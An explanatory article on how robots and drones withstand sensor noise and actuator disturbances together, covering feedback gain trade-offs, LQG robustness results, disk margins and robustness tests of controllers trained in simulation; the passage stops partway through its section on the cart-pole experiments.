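# Robustness of Robots and Drones to Observation Noise and Actuation Disturbances Together

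## What are observation noise and actuation disturbances?

An autonomous robot relies on sensors to measure its position and surroundings and on motors to turn commands into force, and neither is exact. *Observation noise* is any difference between the true state of the robot or its surroundings and the information that reaches its controller. It includes random errors, constant errors such as a compass that points ten degrees wrong all day, and delays such as a camera image that arrives late. *Actuation disturbance* is any difference between the action that the controller commands and the action that the body receives. A robot is robust to such errors, up to a given size, if it keeps doing its task while they last. When both occur in the same run, as they ordinarily do outside a simulator, the robot faces a *joint perturbation*.

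### The feedback loop

A drone holding its position above a mark on the ground repeats the same cycle many times a second. It measures where it is, its controller calculates how to get back to the mark, and its motors move it. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, whether an engineer wrote it as a formula or a neural network learned it by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

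On a real drone, the policy has several layers. PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, part of the manual of an open-source autopilot, show an estimator that combines the sensor readings into one position and a controller that multiplies the distance from the target by a fixed number to get the commanded velocity. Further controllers turn that velocity into acceleration, thrust and tilt. The fixed number, called the *gain*, sets how strongly the action changes when the observation changes. QGroundControl's *PX4TuningComponentCopterPosition 8qml source*, the code of a tuning screen for the same autopilot, offers horizontal gains from 0 to 2 and advises raising the gain for a more responsive drone and lowering it if the drone overshoots. At a gain of 1, a drone whose estimated position is 1 metre from the target flies back at 1 metre per second.

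Write x for the true position, e for the observation noise and d for the actuation disturbance. One turn of the loop is then:

- the policy receives y = x + e
- the policy commands u = policy(y)
- the body receives u + d

An observation error, such as a false position reading, affects a drone's motion only by changing the policy's commands. An actuation disturbance moves the drone directly, and the policy can respond only when the next measurement shows the drone out of place.

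Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, draws the loop in the same way and lists as a bad property of feedback that it "feeds measurement noise into the system". A drone that ignored its sensors would be immune to the noise e, but the first disturbance d would push it off course. O'Reilly's *Chapter 11. Common Feedback Architectures* models the disturbance as acting on the machine's input and "not observable by us", so the controller has a record of the command it sent but not of the input the machine received.

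A sensing error can send a copter off course even when all its motors work properly. According to *Diagnosing some common problems using Logs*, in the manual for the ArduPilot autopilot, electrical interference from motors, battery and wiring can throw off the compass heading, and the copter then flies in circles or heads off in the wrong direction.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated test tasks, describes the loop in a general form for learned policies. One function alters the true state before the policy receives it, and another alters the chosen action before the robot carries it out. The simulator then computes the next state from the true state and the altered action, without using the false observation.

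### One wrong reading, followed for three steps

Suppose the drone hovers exactly on the mark, and we measure its position in metres east of that mark. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the control loop runs twice a second, the gain is 1, and the drone reaches any commanded velocity instantly. Now suppose a single position reading is 1 metre too far east.

In the first step, the drone's true position is 0 but the sensor reads +1, so the policy commands 1 metre per second westward. Half a second later the drone is at −0.5. By the second step the sensor is accurate again and reads −0.5, so the policy commands 0.5 metres per second eastward and the drone reaches −0.25. The third step brings it to −0.125. The single bad reading moved the drone half a metre from 0, and each later step halves that error.

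The table shows the same exercise at three gains, alongside a drone with perfect sensors whose velocity is off by 1 metre per second to the west during the first step.

| Gain | Error in the first step | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Reading wrong by +1 m | −0.100 m | −0.090 m | −0.081 m |
| 0.2 | Velocity wrong by −1 m/s | −0.500 m | −0.450 m | −0.405 m |
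| 1 | Reading wrong by +1 m | −0.500 m | −0.250 m | −0.125 m |
| 1 | Velocity wrong by −1 m/s | −0.500 m | −0.250 m | −0.125 m |
| 2 | Reading wrong by +1 m | −1.000 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 | Velocity wrong by −1 m/s | −0.500 m | 0 m | 0 m |

The higher the gain, the further a wrong reading sends the drone off position. A wrong velocity moves it half a metre off position at any gain, and the policy affects only how fast the drone corrects the error. This creates a trade-off, since a gain high enough to correct motor errors quickly also magnifies sensor errors. At a gain of 1, the two drones fly identical paths and only their logs differ. One log shows a reading of +1 and a command to fly west, while the other shows a reading of 0 and no command, followed by an unexplained displacement of half a metre.

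Persistent errors change where the drone settles. If the reading is always 1 metre too far east, the drone settles 1 metre west of the mark at any gain, because the reading is zero only there. If the velocity is always off by 1 metre per second, the drone settles where its correction cancels that error, which is 5 metres from the mark at a gain of 0.2 and half a metre at a gain of 2. A controller can remove this second offset with an integral term, which adds up past errors and keeps adjusting the correction until the error is zero. Åström shows that any stable loop with such a term comes to rest at zero error. This is the measured error, so integral action can correct for a steady fault in the motors but not for one in the position sensor.

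A real autopilot would not necessarily fully accept a single bad reading, since its estimator compares each measurement with a prediction. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a flight in which outside interference, probably from a radio tower, made the satellite receiver report wrong positions and velocities. Both differed from the predictions by more than a preset threshold, so the vehicle switched to landing.

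### The forms that the errors take

*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) collects 1,396 real drone flights, more than 52 hours in total, with no injected faults. It also catalogues what causes errors in a drone's estimate of its own state, and several of the causes below come from that catalogue.

| Side | Form | Effect | A physical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Random noise | Readings scatter around the truth | Vibration that shakes the gyroscopes and accelerometers |
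| Sensing | Bias | Readings are off by a steady or slowly drifting amount | Calibration error; magnetic fields near the compass |
| Sensing | Wrong scale | Readings are a multiple of the truth | An inertial sensor with the wrong sensitivity setting |
| Sensing | Delay | Readings describe the past | Image processing and data links |
| Sensing | Dropout | Readings stop | A camera that loses its visual landmarks in poor light |
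| Actuation | Random error | Thrust scatters around the command | A partly failing motor that draws uneven current |
| Actuation | Bias | Thrust is off by a steady amount | A wrong mass or battery voltage in the drone's software |
| Actuation | Lost thrust | A motor delivers only a share of the command | A damaged propeller; an overheating motor |
| Actuation | Saturation | Commands beyond a limit have no further effect | A rotor already at top speed |
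| Actuation | Rate limit | The action changes more slowly than the command | A motor too weak to spin up its rotor at once |
| Actuation | Delay | Commands take effect late | The link from computer to motors |

Some actuation disturbances are larger than they look. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) models wear and propeller damage as one motor that turns at 80 to 90% of its commanded speed. Thrust grows with the square of speed, so the motor can lose up to 36% of its thrust. At that maximum, if the other three motors hold steady, the drone loses 9% of its lift, and the imbalance also twists it. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) attributes a steady gap between expected and actual thrust to wrong values for mass, thrust coefficient or battery voltage. Even healthy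 motors take time to respond. *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) simulates a motor lag of 0.076 seconds, or about fifteen of the simulation's 0.005-second time steps.

One physical fault can also produce both kinds of error. According to Kabaoglu and Sariel, a worn or unbalanced propeller distorts sensor readings and distributes force unevenly. They also describe voltage drops that restart the satellite receiver in mid-flight. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) notes that supply voltage also affects rotor thrust. A weak battery can therefore corrupt position readings and thrust at the same time. Treating the two errors as independent would be wrong for such faults.

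Designers of learned controllers must choose the size of these errors and delays when they vary a simulator's properties at random during training, a practice called domain randomisation. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), image coordinates shift by up to 10 pixels, the loop lags by about 35 milliseconds, and thrust departs from the command by up to 10%. The delay stays fixed for a whole flight, but the thrust error changes at every time step, so it largely cancels out over a second of flying, as a lasting error of the same size would not. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies each control input by up to 20% and imitates delay by feeding the simulated drone an average of past commands over an 80-millisecond window. Designers choose most such figures themselves, though the tilt-rotor project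 estimated its delays from data on the real machine.

### External forces

Wind can move a drone even when its sensors and motors work correctly, and authors differ on whether it counts as an actuation disturbance. Control theory often groups outside forces with actuator errors. Åström's standard example of a disturbance at the input is the slope of a road. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also groups them, using 5% random variation in the drone's simulated movement to represent both inaccurate control and wind.

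*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) separates actuation errors from external forces. On its simulated drone, actuation errors change the thrust of individual motors, while wind is a force on the centre of mass. Its other test system is a cart on a rail with a pole balanced on top. An actuation error pushes the cart, while an external force taps the top of the pole, which the motor cannot push directly. A drone cannot push directly against a side wind either, because its rotors push only along its own vertical axis. It must first tilt, by about 6 degrees for a sideways force of a tenth of its weight. A tenth of the drone's weight is also the largest random force along each axis in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026),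 which randomises the drone's dynamics, its observations and outside forces as separate groups. If a study combines wind with motor error, readers cannot tell which of them the policy withstood.

### Random errors and worst-case errors

An error's limit says little about its harm until one knows how the error picks its values. Gu and colleagues distinguish random disturbances, drawn from a bell-shaped or uniform distribution, from adversarial ones, where an opponent chooses the most damaging value within a prescribed set. The size of that set is the *perturbation budget*. (They also let a large language model play the opponent: it receives the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state.)

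Worst-case errors can push the hovering drone much further off its mark than random ones of the same maximum size. Suppose each position reading is off by at most 1 metre and the gain is 1. If the errors are independent and uniformly random, they partly cancel, and the drone is typically about 0.33 metres from the mark. An opponent with the same 1-metre limit can hold it 1 metre away by shifting every reading 1 metre east, as a miscalibrated sensor might. Worst-case analysis is therefore useful even where nobody would attack the robot. An opponent of this kind can also be used in training (adversarial training). In a control loop that tends to oscillate, the worst error must change direction in time with the oscillation rather than stay constant.

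### Errors that change the loop itself

So far e and d have been additive: they push the drone about but leave its way of responding alone. Scale errors are of another kind. *Asymptotic Tracking Control of Uncertain MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (2022) writes the delivered action as an effectiveness factor times the command, plus an unknown offset. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) describes a faulty sensor in the same manner, with a multiplier that should be 1 and an offset that should be 0. Put both into the hovering example, with K for the gain, h for the half-second step, s for the sensor's scale and ρ for the share of the command that the motors deliver:

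new x = (1 − h·K·s·ρ)·x − h·K·ρ·e + h·d

The scale errors are inside the bracket, which determines whether a displaced drone returns to its target position, and the additive errors are outside it. At a gain of 2 the bracket is 1 − s·ρ, and once s·ρ exceeds 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. The loop's *stability margin* is how much further s·ρ can rise before that happens. A sensor that reads 50% too high reduces this margin, as do motors that deliver 50% too much, but the drone still settles with either fault alone. With both faults, s·ρ is 2.25 and each swing is a quarter larger than the last.

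*The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) makes the same distinction for attacks on networked machines. Additive attacks shift the response, while multiplicative ones also alter the feedback and may endanger stability. Lost thrust is both multiplicative and additive. It weakens the feedback loop, and because a hovering drone constantly commands thrust to stay up, it also acts as a steady downward push.

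Delay also changes the loop, even though it doesn't alter the size of any signal. If the gain in the example is 2, each reading arrives one step late, and a gust puts the drone 1 metre west of the mark, its successive positions are −1, −1, 0, +1, +1, 0, −1, repeating indefinitely, whereas without the delay it would return to the mark in a single step. The result is the same whether the half-second delay occurs in the camera or on the way to the motors. Delay can make control impossible for a machine that falls over when left alone. Åström calculates that a person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds can robustly balance a stick only if it is longer than about half a metre, while a camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one of 4 centimetres.

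Saturation has no effect until a command reaches the actuator's limit, after which increasing the command further changes nothing. PX4 prioritizes vertical thrust over horizontal thrust, so a drone that needs 80% of its permitted thrust to hold its height has at most 60% available to resist wind (the two combine as the perpendicular sides of a right triangle). PX4 also caps the velocity that its position controller can request. Without this cap, a 50-metre error in satellite positioning, at a gain of 1, would command the drone to fly at 50 metres per second.

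## Why can the two errors not be handled separately?

Even for the hovering drone, sensor noise and motor errors cannot be handled separately, because both pass through the same gain and the value that suits one does not suit the other. Dividing the work therefore fails when one engineer filters the sensor noise, another makes the controller strong enough to overcome motor errors, and each tests one half with the other half perfect.

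### One gain for two errors

Suppose that both errors strike the drone at random at every step:

- x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)
- y(t) = x(t) + v(t)
- u(t) = −k·y(t)

Here w is the actuation disturbance and v is the observation noise. They are independent of each other and of their own past values, with variances (average squares) W and V. In each step, the drone tries to remove a fraction k of the measured displacement, so the earlier gain of 2 with half-second steps corresponds to k = 1.

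Putting the second and third lines into the first gives x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t) − k·v(t) + w(t). The three terms are independent, so their variances add. Once the variance of the position has settled at some value P, it must satisfy

P = (1 − k)²·P + k²·V + W

and since 1 − (1 − k)² = k(2 − k), this becomes

P = (W + k²·V) / (k(2 − k)), for k between 0 and 2.

With W = V = 1 the formula gives these values:

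| k | Variance from the disturbance | Variance from the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 0.05 | 5.32 |
| 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 4.33 |

At k = 0.1, nearly all of the error is drift that the drone corrects too slowly. At k = 1.5, most of it is sensor noise that the controller has turned into motion. The best gain solves V·k² + W·k − W = 0, where V is the variance of the sensor noise and W is the variance of the drift added at each step, so it depends only on the ratio of the two. The best gain is 0.618 when the variances are equal and 0.39 if the sensor's typical error doubles. When both variances are 1 and the errors are normally distributed, no controller can achieve a position error variance below 1.62, however much memory or computing power it has.

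An engineer who tests with the disturbance alone will choose a gain of k = 1, which cancels each displacement in a single step. Once the noise is back, this gain produces 24% more variance than the best gain. Testing with the noise alone leads the engineer to choose k = 0, which lets the drone drift without limit once the disturbance is back.

### S + T = 1

The formula for P lumps slow and fast errors together. Looking at one frequency at a time reveals a limit that no choice of controller removes. Let D be the drift that the disturbance would cause with the controller switched off. Let L be the loop transfer function, which gives the size and timing of the correction that controller and body together produce for a measured displacement at each frequency. Then x = D − L·(x + v), and solving for x gives

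x = S·D − T·v, where S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

The *sensitivity* S is the share of the drift that remains under feedback. The *complementary sensitivity* T is the share of the noise that becomes motion. Their sum is (1 + L)/(1 + L), which is 1 for every controller.

S and T are complex numbers, each with a size and a shift in timing, so their sizes must add up to at least 1. A loop that removes 90% of the drift at some frequency therefore passes on at least 90% of the noise there. Both sizes can also exceed 1. At k = 1.5, if drift and noise change sign at every step, the drone multiplies the drift by 4 and the noise by 3. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives an example of a smoother loop that also amplifies both, L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), where s stands for frequency. For errors that repeat about every 3.2 seconds, that loop amplifies drift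 about 2.4 times and noise about twice.

The same rule holds for machines with several sensors and motors, with matrices in place of numbers. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), a workshop lecture, derives it separately at the machine's outputs and inputs.

Engineers work within the rule by making L large at low frequencies, where thrust bias and wind mostly lie, and small at high frequencies, where sensor noise mostly lies. This works only as far as the two errors occupy separate frequency ranges. A compass that is wrong by ten degrees all day has a slow error, and a loop that suppresses slow drift follows that error almost completely. The rule puts no limit on v itself, so a better sensor, or a second one whose errors fall at other frequencies, leaves less noise for T to pass on.

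### When the damage adds and when it does not

The equation x = S·D − T·v is a sum, so in a linear loop the motion under both errors is the sum of the motions under each alone. This property is called superposition. If the errors are independent, their variances also add, as the columns of the first table do. The interaction is zero, so an engineer who has measured each error's effect on a fixed controller can predict their combined effect without a joint test, but choosing the controller still requires knowing both errors.

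The variance also depends on whether the two errors are correlated. If w and v have covariance C at each step, the numerator of the formula becomes W + k²·V − 2k·C. At k = 0.618 and W = V = 1, the variance is 0.17 if the errors always match, 1.62 if they are unrelated, and 3.07 if they are always opposite. A common cause such as a failing battery could make C positive or negative. An adversary who controls both errors will choose the sign that increases the variance. With k = 1 and each error limited to 1 unit, the adversary can hold the drone 1 unit off target through either error alone and 2 units through both. The distances add, but the combined squared error is 4, while the separate squared errors sum to only 2.

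The choice of score can also make the two errors interact, even when they do not interact in the drone's motion. Suppose that the errors are normally distributed, k = 1, and the drone hits a wall if it strays more than 3 units from the mark. It spends 0.27% of its steps beyond that distance under either error alone, and 3.4% under both. That is about six times the sum of the separate rates, although the variances only add.

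Saturation makes the two errors interact in the motion itself. With k = 1 again and motors that can move the drone by at most 1 unit per step, a thrust bias of 0.8 units per step leaves the drone resting 0.8 units from the mark. A sensor that reads alternately 0.5 units too high and too low makes it swing between +0.5 and −0.5. In both cases every command stays within the limit. When the two errors occur together, the drone swings between 1.3 and 1.1, rather than between 1.3 and 0.3 as superposition would give, because the limit cuts off the strong corrections and leaves the weak ones unchanged. The mean square displacement is therefore 1.45 instead of 0.89, and the average displacement is 1.2 instead of 0.8, an increase of half, although the noise alone causes no average displacement.

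Rate limits act in a similar way. A motor that keeps up with small commands falls behind large ones, and noise and disturbance together produce larger commands than either does alone. The extra lag reduces the loop's stability margin. An experiment on a boat measured this general kind of interaction between the two errors (see *What has happened on real vehicles?*).

### When errors multiply

Scale errors break superposition even where no limit is reached, because they multiply each other inside the loop, as in the earlier example with 50% errors. If the motors deliver a fraction *a* more than commanded and the sensor reads a fraction *s* too high, the loop gain is *k*(1 + *a*)(1 + *s*), which must stay below 2. The table below shows the outcomes for *k* = 1.2 and errors of 30%. Its last column adds the random errors from the first example, with *W* = *V* = 1.

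| Fault | Loop gain | Factor on the displacement per step | Position variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | −0.20 | 2.54 |
| Motors 30% too strong | 1.56 | −0.56 | 5.00 |
| Sensor reads 30% too high | 1.56 | −0.56 | 3.55 |
| Both | 2.03 | −1.03 | Grows without limit |

Adding the effects of the two single faults would predict a variance of about 6. With both faults present, the drone actually never settles, and its swings double in size roughly every 25 steps, or 12 seconds at two steps a second. A short test flight could therefore miss the problem.

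The two errors multiply, so the limit on each depends on the size of the other. At a gain of k = 1.2, the loop is stable only if the product (1 + a)(1 + s) stays below 1.67. One error alone may therefore reach 66%, but two equal errors may reach only 29% each. A specification that allows 60% error in the motors and 60% in the sensor, based on separate tests, permits combinations far outside the stable range. At the noise-optimal gain of 0.618, the limit rises to 3.24, which allows two equal errors of almost 80% each, so tuning this loop for noise also makes it more tolerant of scale errors.

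Opposite faults can hide each other. Suppose a drone has a loop gain of 1.2 without faults. If its motors deliver only 60% of the command and its sensor reads double, the gain is 1.44 and the drone flies acceptably. Correctly replacing the motors then raises the gain to 2.4 and makes the drone unstable, because the sensor still reads double.

### The guarantee that an estimator removes

Control theorists met this problem in the 1970s, in a method that seemed to justify designing the controller and the state estimator separately. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) uses a linear model of the machine to find the constant gains that minimize the sum of squared displacement and squared control effort, assuming the controller knows every position and velocity exactly. When the sensors are noisy or incomplete, the designer adds a Kalman filter, an estimator that blends the model's prediction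 with each new measurement in the proportion that minimizes the average squared error.

Engineers call the combination the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. If the model is exact, they can design the filter and the regulator's gains independently and still get the best possible average performance. The gains do not depend on the noise, and the filter does not depend on the cost function. In this case, the two errors can be handled separately, by a filter and gains that work in the same loop.

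Handling the two errors separately causes trouble when the model is wrong. Safonov and Athans (1977) proved in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* that the regulator alone stays stable under a variety of large errors in the machine's dynamics. Postlethwaite (2000) gives the usual figures in an archived email, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*. The regulator stays stable if each motor delivers at least half the commanded action, with no upper limit, or if its response lags by up to 60 degrees, where 360 degrees is one full cycle of an oscillation. Controllers that act in discrete steps only approach these figures as the steps get shorter, which is why the stepwise drone above has an upper limit on its motor strength.

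The guarantee comes from a bound on S. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) considers loops in which the size of 1 + L never falls below some number α, with α at most 1. Such a loop tolerates gain factors between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 − α), or phase shifts up to the angle whose cosine is 1 − α²/2. The regulator achieves α = 1, so it tolerates gain factors from one half to infinity, or phase shifts up to 60 degrees. The size of S also never exceeds 1, so the regulator amplifies drift at no frequency. In machines with several motors, however, an unfavourable matrix of weights for the motors' effort can make the margins vanishingly small, as Lehtomaki and colleagues show by constructing such a regulator.

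Whether any such guarantee survives once a filter supplies the state was an open question until Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered it. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His counterexample is a small unstable machine with one motor and one sensor:

- rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
- rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w
- y = x₁ + v

The noise v has intensity 1 and the disturbance w has intensity σ. The cost is q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Doyle lets the motor deliver m times the command while the filter's model still assumes m = 1, and finds that the loop can be stable only if

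m < 1 + 1/(d·f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

With q = σ = 1 and a perfectly known state, the loop is stable for any m above 0.47. When a filter estimates the state, m must lie between 0.92 and 1.06. Raising σ to 10,000 lowers the upper limit to 1.0023, so a motor that is 0.25% too strong makes the machine unstable.

The filter bases its predictions on the command that the controller sent, not the force that the motor delivered. When the two differ, the estimate moves away from the truth in proportion to the command. The actuation error thus returns to the controller as an observation error that depends on the controller's own actions. A filter designed for random, independent sensor noise does not protect against this.

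Doyle also found that the margins shrink as the designer penalizes control effort less or assumes a larger disturbance. Practitioners at the time often made these changes hoping to make their designs more robust. Doyle reports that margins can be just as small for machines that are stable without control. His result shows that optimality does not guarantee robustness, though it does not show that every LQG controller is fragile. He concludes that designers must check the margins of each design.

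### Recovering the margin, at a price

In *Robustness with observers*, Doyle and Stein (1979) describe a method, called *loop transfer recovery*, for adjusting the estimator so that the loop approaches the one with a perfectly known state, including its stability margins. The designer computes the estimator as if the motors were much noisier than they are. The resulting estimator relies less on predictions from past commands and more on the measurements, so a wrong assumption about the motors does less harm.

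The effect of the pretended noise depends on where it enters. In the counterexample it disturbs both states equally, and adding more of it makes the loop more fragile. Loop transfer recovery adds it where the motor acts, in this case to x₂ only. The table shows the calculated benefits and drawbacks for Doyle's machine, again with q = 1. Jitter is the typical size of the fluctuations that an unchanged sensor causes in the motor command, relative to the first row.

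| Pretended motor noise (intensity) | Stable if the motor delivers | Jitter in the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 of the command | 1 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.46 | 5.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | 27 |
| (state known exactly) | 0.47 upwards | – |

Tolerating a motor error of about a quarter in either direction less than doubles the jitter. The jitter rises steeply as the tolerance approaches the full guaranteed margin, and on a real machine it would heat the motors and use up thrust they need for other purposes. If the jitter saturates the motors, the linear analysis behind the margin no longer applies. As in the scalar loop, the controller must rely on its sensor to tolerate motor error, but on its model of the motor to tolerate sensor noise.

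Also, the procedure can restore only part of the margin for machines that first move the wrong way. For example, an aircraft with a tail elevator sinks briefly before it climbs. Another family of estimators tracks the disturbance as well as the state (see *Can a robot correct both errors while it runs?*).

### Testing one channel at a time

Errors can enter a machine with several motors and sensors at many points, and the simplest test introduces an error at one point while keeping the others error-free. Lehtomaki and colleagues quote a United States military specification for flight control that prescribed this procedure. They object that real errors are not limited to one point. When an aircraft changes speed or altitude, the air pressure on its control surfaces changes, which alters the effectiveness of all of them at once.

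In one example, the determinant of 1 + L, a summary figure for the whole machine, does not depend on how strongly the second motor pushes the first state, although that coupling determines how fragile the machine is. Read as if it described a single loop, the determinant looks excellent, with no upper limit on gain and a phase margin of 106 degrees. But if the coupling is 100 times as strong as the direct effect, a leak of just over 4% of the first motor's command into the second, with the sign reversed, destabilises the machine.

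The best-known warning is a simplified spinning satellite from Doyle (1979), in *Robustness of multiloop linear feedback systems*. Its two axes turn into each other as it spins:

- rate of change of x₁ = 10x₂ + u₁, and y₁ = x₁ + 10x₂
- rate of change of x₂ = −10x₁ + u₂, and y₂ = x₂ − 10x₁

The controller sets u₁ = −y₁ and u₂ = −y₂. Seiler and colleagues report that the loop is very robust when any one channel is tested alone. That channel's gain may take any positive value, and its phase may shift by up to 90 degrees. But if the first motor delivers 90% of its command and the second delivers 110%, the satellite is unstable.

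The algebra shows where the single-channel test goes wrong. If the motors deliver f₁ and f₂ times their commands, the satellite is stable for positive f₁ and f₂ only if

f₁·f₂ + 100·(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0.

If one motor is perfect, the second term is zero and the other motor may have any positive strength. With 0.9 and 1.1, the sum is 0.99 − 1.00, just below zero. The 100 is the square of the spin rate, so the faster the satellite spins, the smaller the pair of errors it can tolerate. The direction of the errors also matters. If both motors deliver 110%, the sum is 2.21 and the satellite is safe. A sagging battery that weakens both motors equally would do little harm, but slightly unequal wear would be dangerous.

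Sensor errors enter the same formula. If each sensor multiplies its reading by a scale factor, f₁ becomes the product of the first motor's strength and the first sensor's scale factor, and likewise for f₂. If the first motor is 5% weak, the second is 5% strong, and the sensors are perfect, the sum is 0.75 and the satellite is stable. The same pattern of 5% errors in the sensors, with perfect motors, also gives 0.75. With both sets of errors together, the sum is −0.004 and the satellite is unstable. An engineer who tested all the motors at once, then all the sensors at once, could therefore see both tests pass by a wide margin and miss the instability.

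### Disk margins

Seiler and colleagues set out a measure that covers such combinations. In a single loop, they multiply L by a complex number f. Its size stands for a gain error and its angle for a phase shift, such as the one that a delay causes. The traditional gain margin varies only the size and the traditional phase margin varies only the angle. Their symmetric disk margin varies both, by letting f range over

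f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), for every complex δ smaller in size than α.

For example, when α is 2/3, this set includes every gain from one half to double, every phase shift up to about 37 degrees, and many combinations of smaller gain and phase errors. The disk margin is the largest α at which the loop remains stable for every f in the set. It equals 2 divided by the peak size of S − T. Since S + T = 1, S − T is large only at frequencies where both S and T are large. A loop that strongly amplifies drift and noise at the same frequency therefore also tolerates little error in its own gain and timing.

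The loop L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) shows how much the traditional gain and phase margins can leave out. Its gain alone can rise to 3.6 times the design value, or its phase alone can lag by 29.1 degrees (a delay of about 0.29 seconds), before the loop becomes unstable. Its disk margin is 0.46, and a gain only 23% too high combined with a lag of 23 degrees (about 0.21 seconds) brings it to the edge of instability. On a robot with one sensor and one motor, these errors could come from a motor 23% too strong and a slow camera. Their order in a single loop does not matter, because stability depends only on the product of all the factors.

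Seiler and colleagues construct a more extreme loop. Its gain margin runs from 0.2 to 2.1 and its phase margin is 45 degrees, yet a small combination of the two errors destabilises it. They remark that engineers who shaped loops by hand seldom produced such a design, because simple controllers have too few adjustable parts. Automatic optimisation over a rich class of controllers can produce one, because it may improve both traditional margins while making the loop more fragile to combined errors.

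With several motors and sensors, each place where an error can enter gets its own factor f, and all of them vary independently within disks of the same size. In 1982 Doyle, in *Analysis of Feedback Systems With Structured Uncertainties*, took up the case of simultaneous errors at a machine's inputs and outputs. One shortcut treats them as a single large error without structure, which can make the machine look arbitrarily worse than it is. The other treats them one at a time, which can make it look arbitrarily better. To find the true answer he defined the *structured singular value*, μ. If M is the matrix that describes how the rest of the loop connects the error points, then

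μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest set of errors δ₁, δ₂, … that makes the loop unstable at that frequency).

The multi-loop disk margin is 1 divided by the peak of μ over all frequencies. Computing μ exactly is hard in general, so software calculates upper and lower bounds. For the satellite's motors, NASA's code bounds the margin between 0.0997 and 0.0999.

That margin means the satellite tolerates independent gain errors of about 10% in its two motors, and the result is the same for its two sensors. When all four vary at once, Seiler and colleagues find a margin of 0.0498, which allows errors of about 5% in each, half the size allowed when only the motors or only the sensors vary.

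Less contrived machines lose margin too, though not so dramatically. NASA's lecture works through a cascade like the one in a drone's autopilot, where a slow outer loop gives commands to a fast inner one. It varies the gain and phase at the input of the inner stage, then at the input of the outer stage, then at both. Expressed as the gain errors that the loop is sure to tolerate, the results are:

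| Speed of the inner and outer loops | Inner stage alone | Outer stage alone | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 5 radians per second | 0.24 to 4.2 | 0.23 to 4.3 | 0.41 to 2.4 |
| 30 and 15 radians per second | 0.43 to 2.3 | 0.53 to 1.9 | 0.69 to 1.5 |

According to NASA, a common rule of thumb is that a machine should tolerate half to double the gain at every input, with the gains varying independently. Both designs come close to or exceed that range when one stage varies at a time, but only the first design does when both stages vary. The first design's outer loop is six times slower than its inner loop, which keeps the two from disturbing each other. NASA adds that large machines often cannot meet the rule, because the margin tends to fall as the number of inputs and outputs grows. The required margin is then a matter of judgement.

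A disk margin describes a linear model near one operating condition. It covers scaling errors, lost thrust and delay, but it does not bound how far random noise will push the robot, and it ignores saturation and rate limits. The calculation also produces the worst combination of errors. Seiler and colleagues show how to turn that combination into ordinary filters, which an engineer can insert at the sensors and motors of a detailed nonlinear simulation to see what the robot does when its actuators reach their limits.

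## Which error does more harm to controllers trained in simulation?

Disk margins require a formula for the loop, which a neural network trained by trial and error doesn't have. Researchers instead add errors to a simulation and measure how far the score falls. Most of the comparisons below found observation noise more damaging than actuation disturbance, but the ranking changes with the timing of the error, how the policy learned, and the units used to measure each error.

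### An early comparison on the cart-pole

In 2022 Glossop and colleagues tested four learning algorithms on the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves along a rail to balance a pole. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves a policy while limiting the size of each change. SAC (soft actor-critic) rewards the policy for varied actions as well as for task performance. RARL and RAP are designed for robustness and train the policy against opponents, which tap the pole in RARL and disturb the motor in RAP. None of the four was trained with any other disturbances. The researchers then injected disturbances of five shapes into the observations, the actions or the forces on the pole, and averaged each score over 25 episodes of at most 250 steps.

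| Shape of the disturbance | On the actions | On the observations |
|---|---|---|
| White noise (new random value each step) | Little loss | Little loss |
| Step (sudden and lasting) | PPO nearly perfect up to 5 newtons, then a steep fall | Steep fall, with PPO the best |
| Impulse (two steps long) | Sharp fall at higher magnitudes | Almost no loss, even at very high values |
| Sawtooth wave | Moderate loss, with PPO the best | All four soon fail |
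| Triangle wave | Slightly more loss than with the sawtooth | All four fail even earlier |

Random taps on the pole did more harm than white noise in either actions or observations. RARL and RAP did not consistently outperform PPO, which trains without an opponent.

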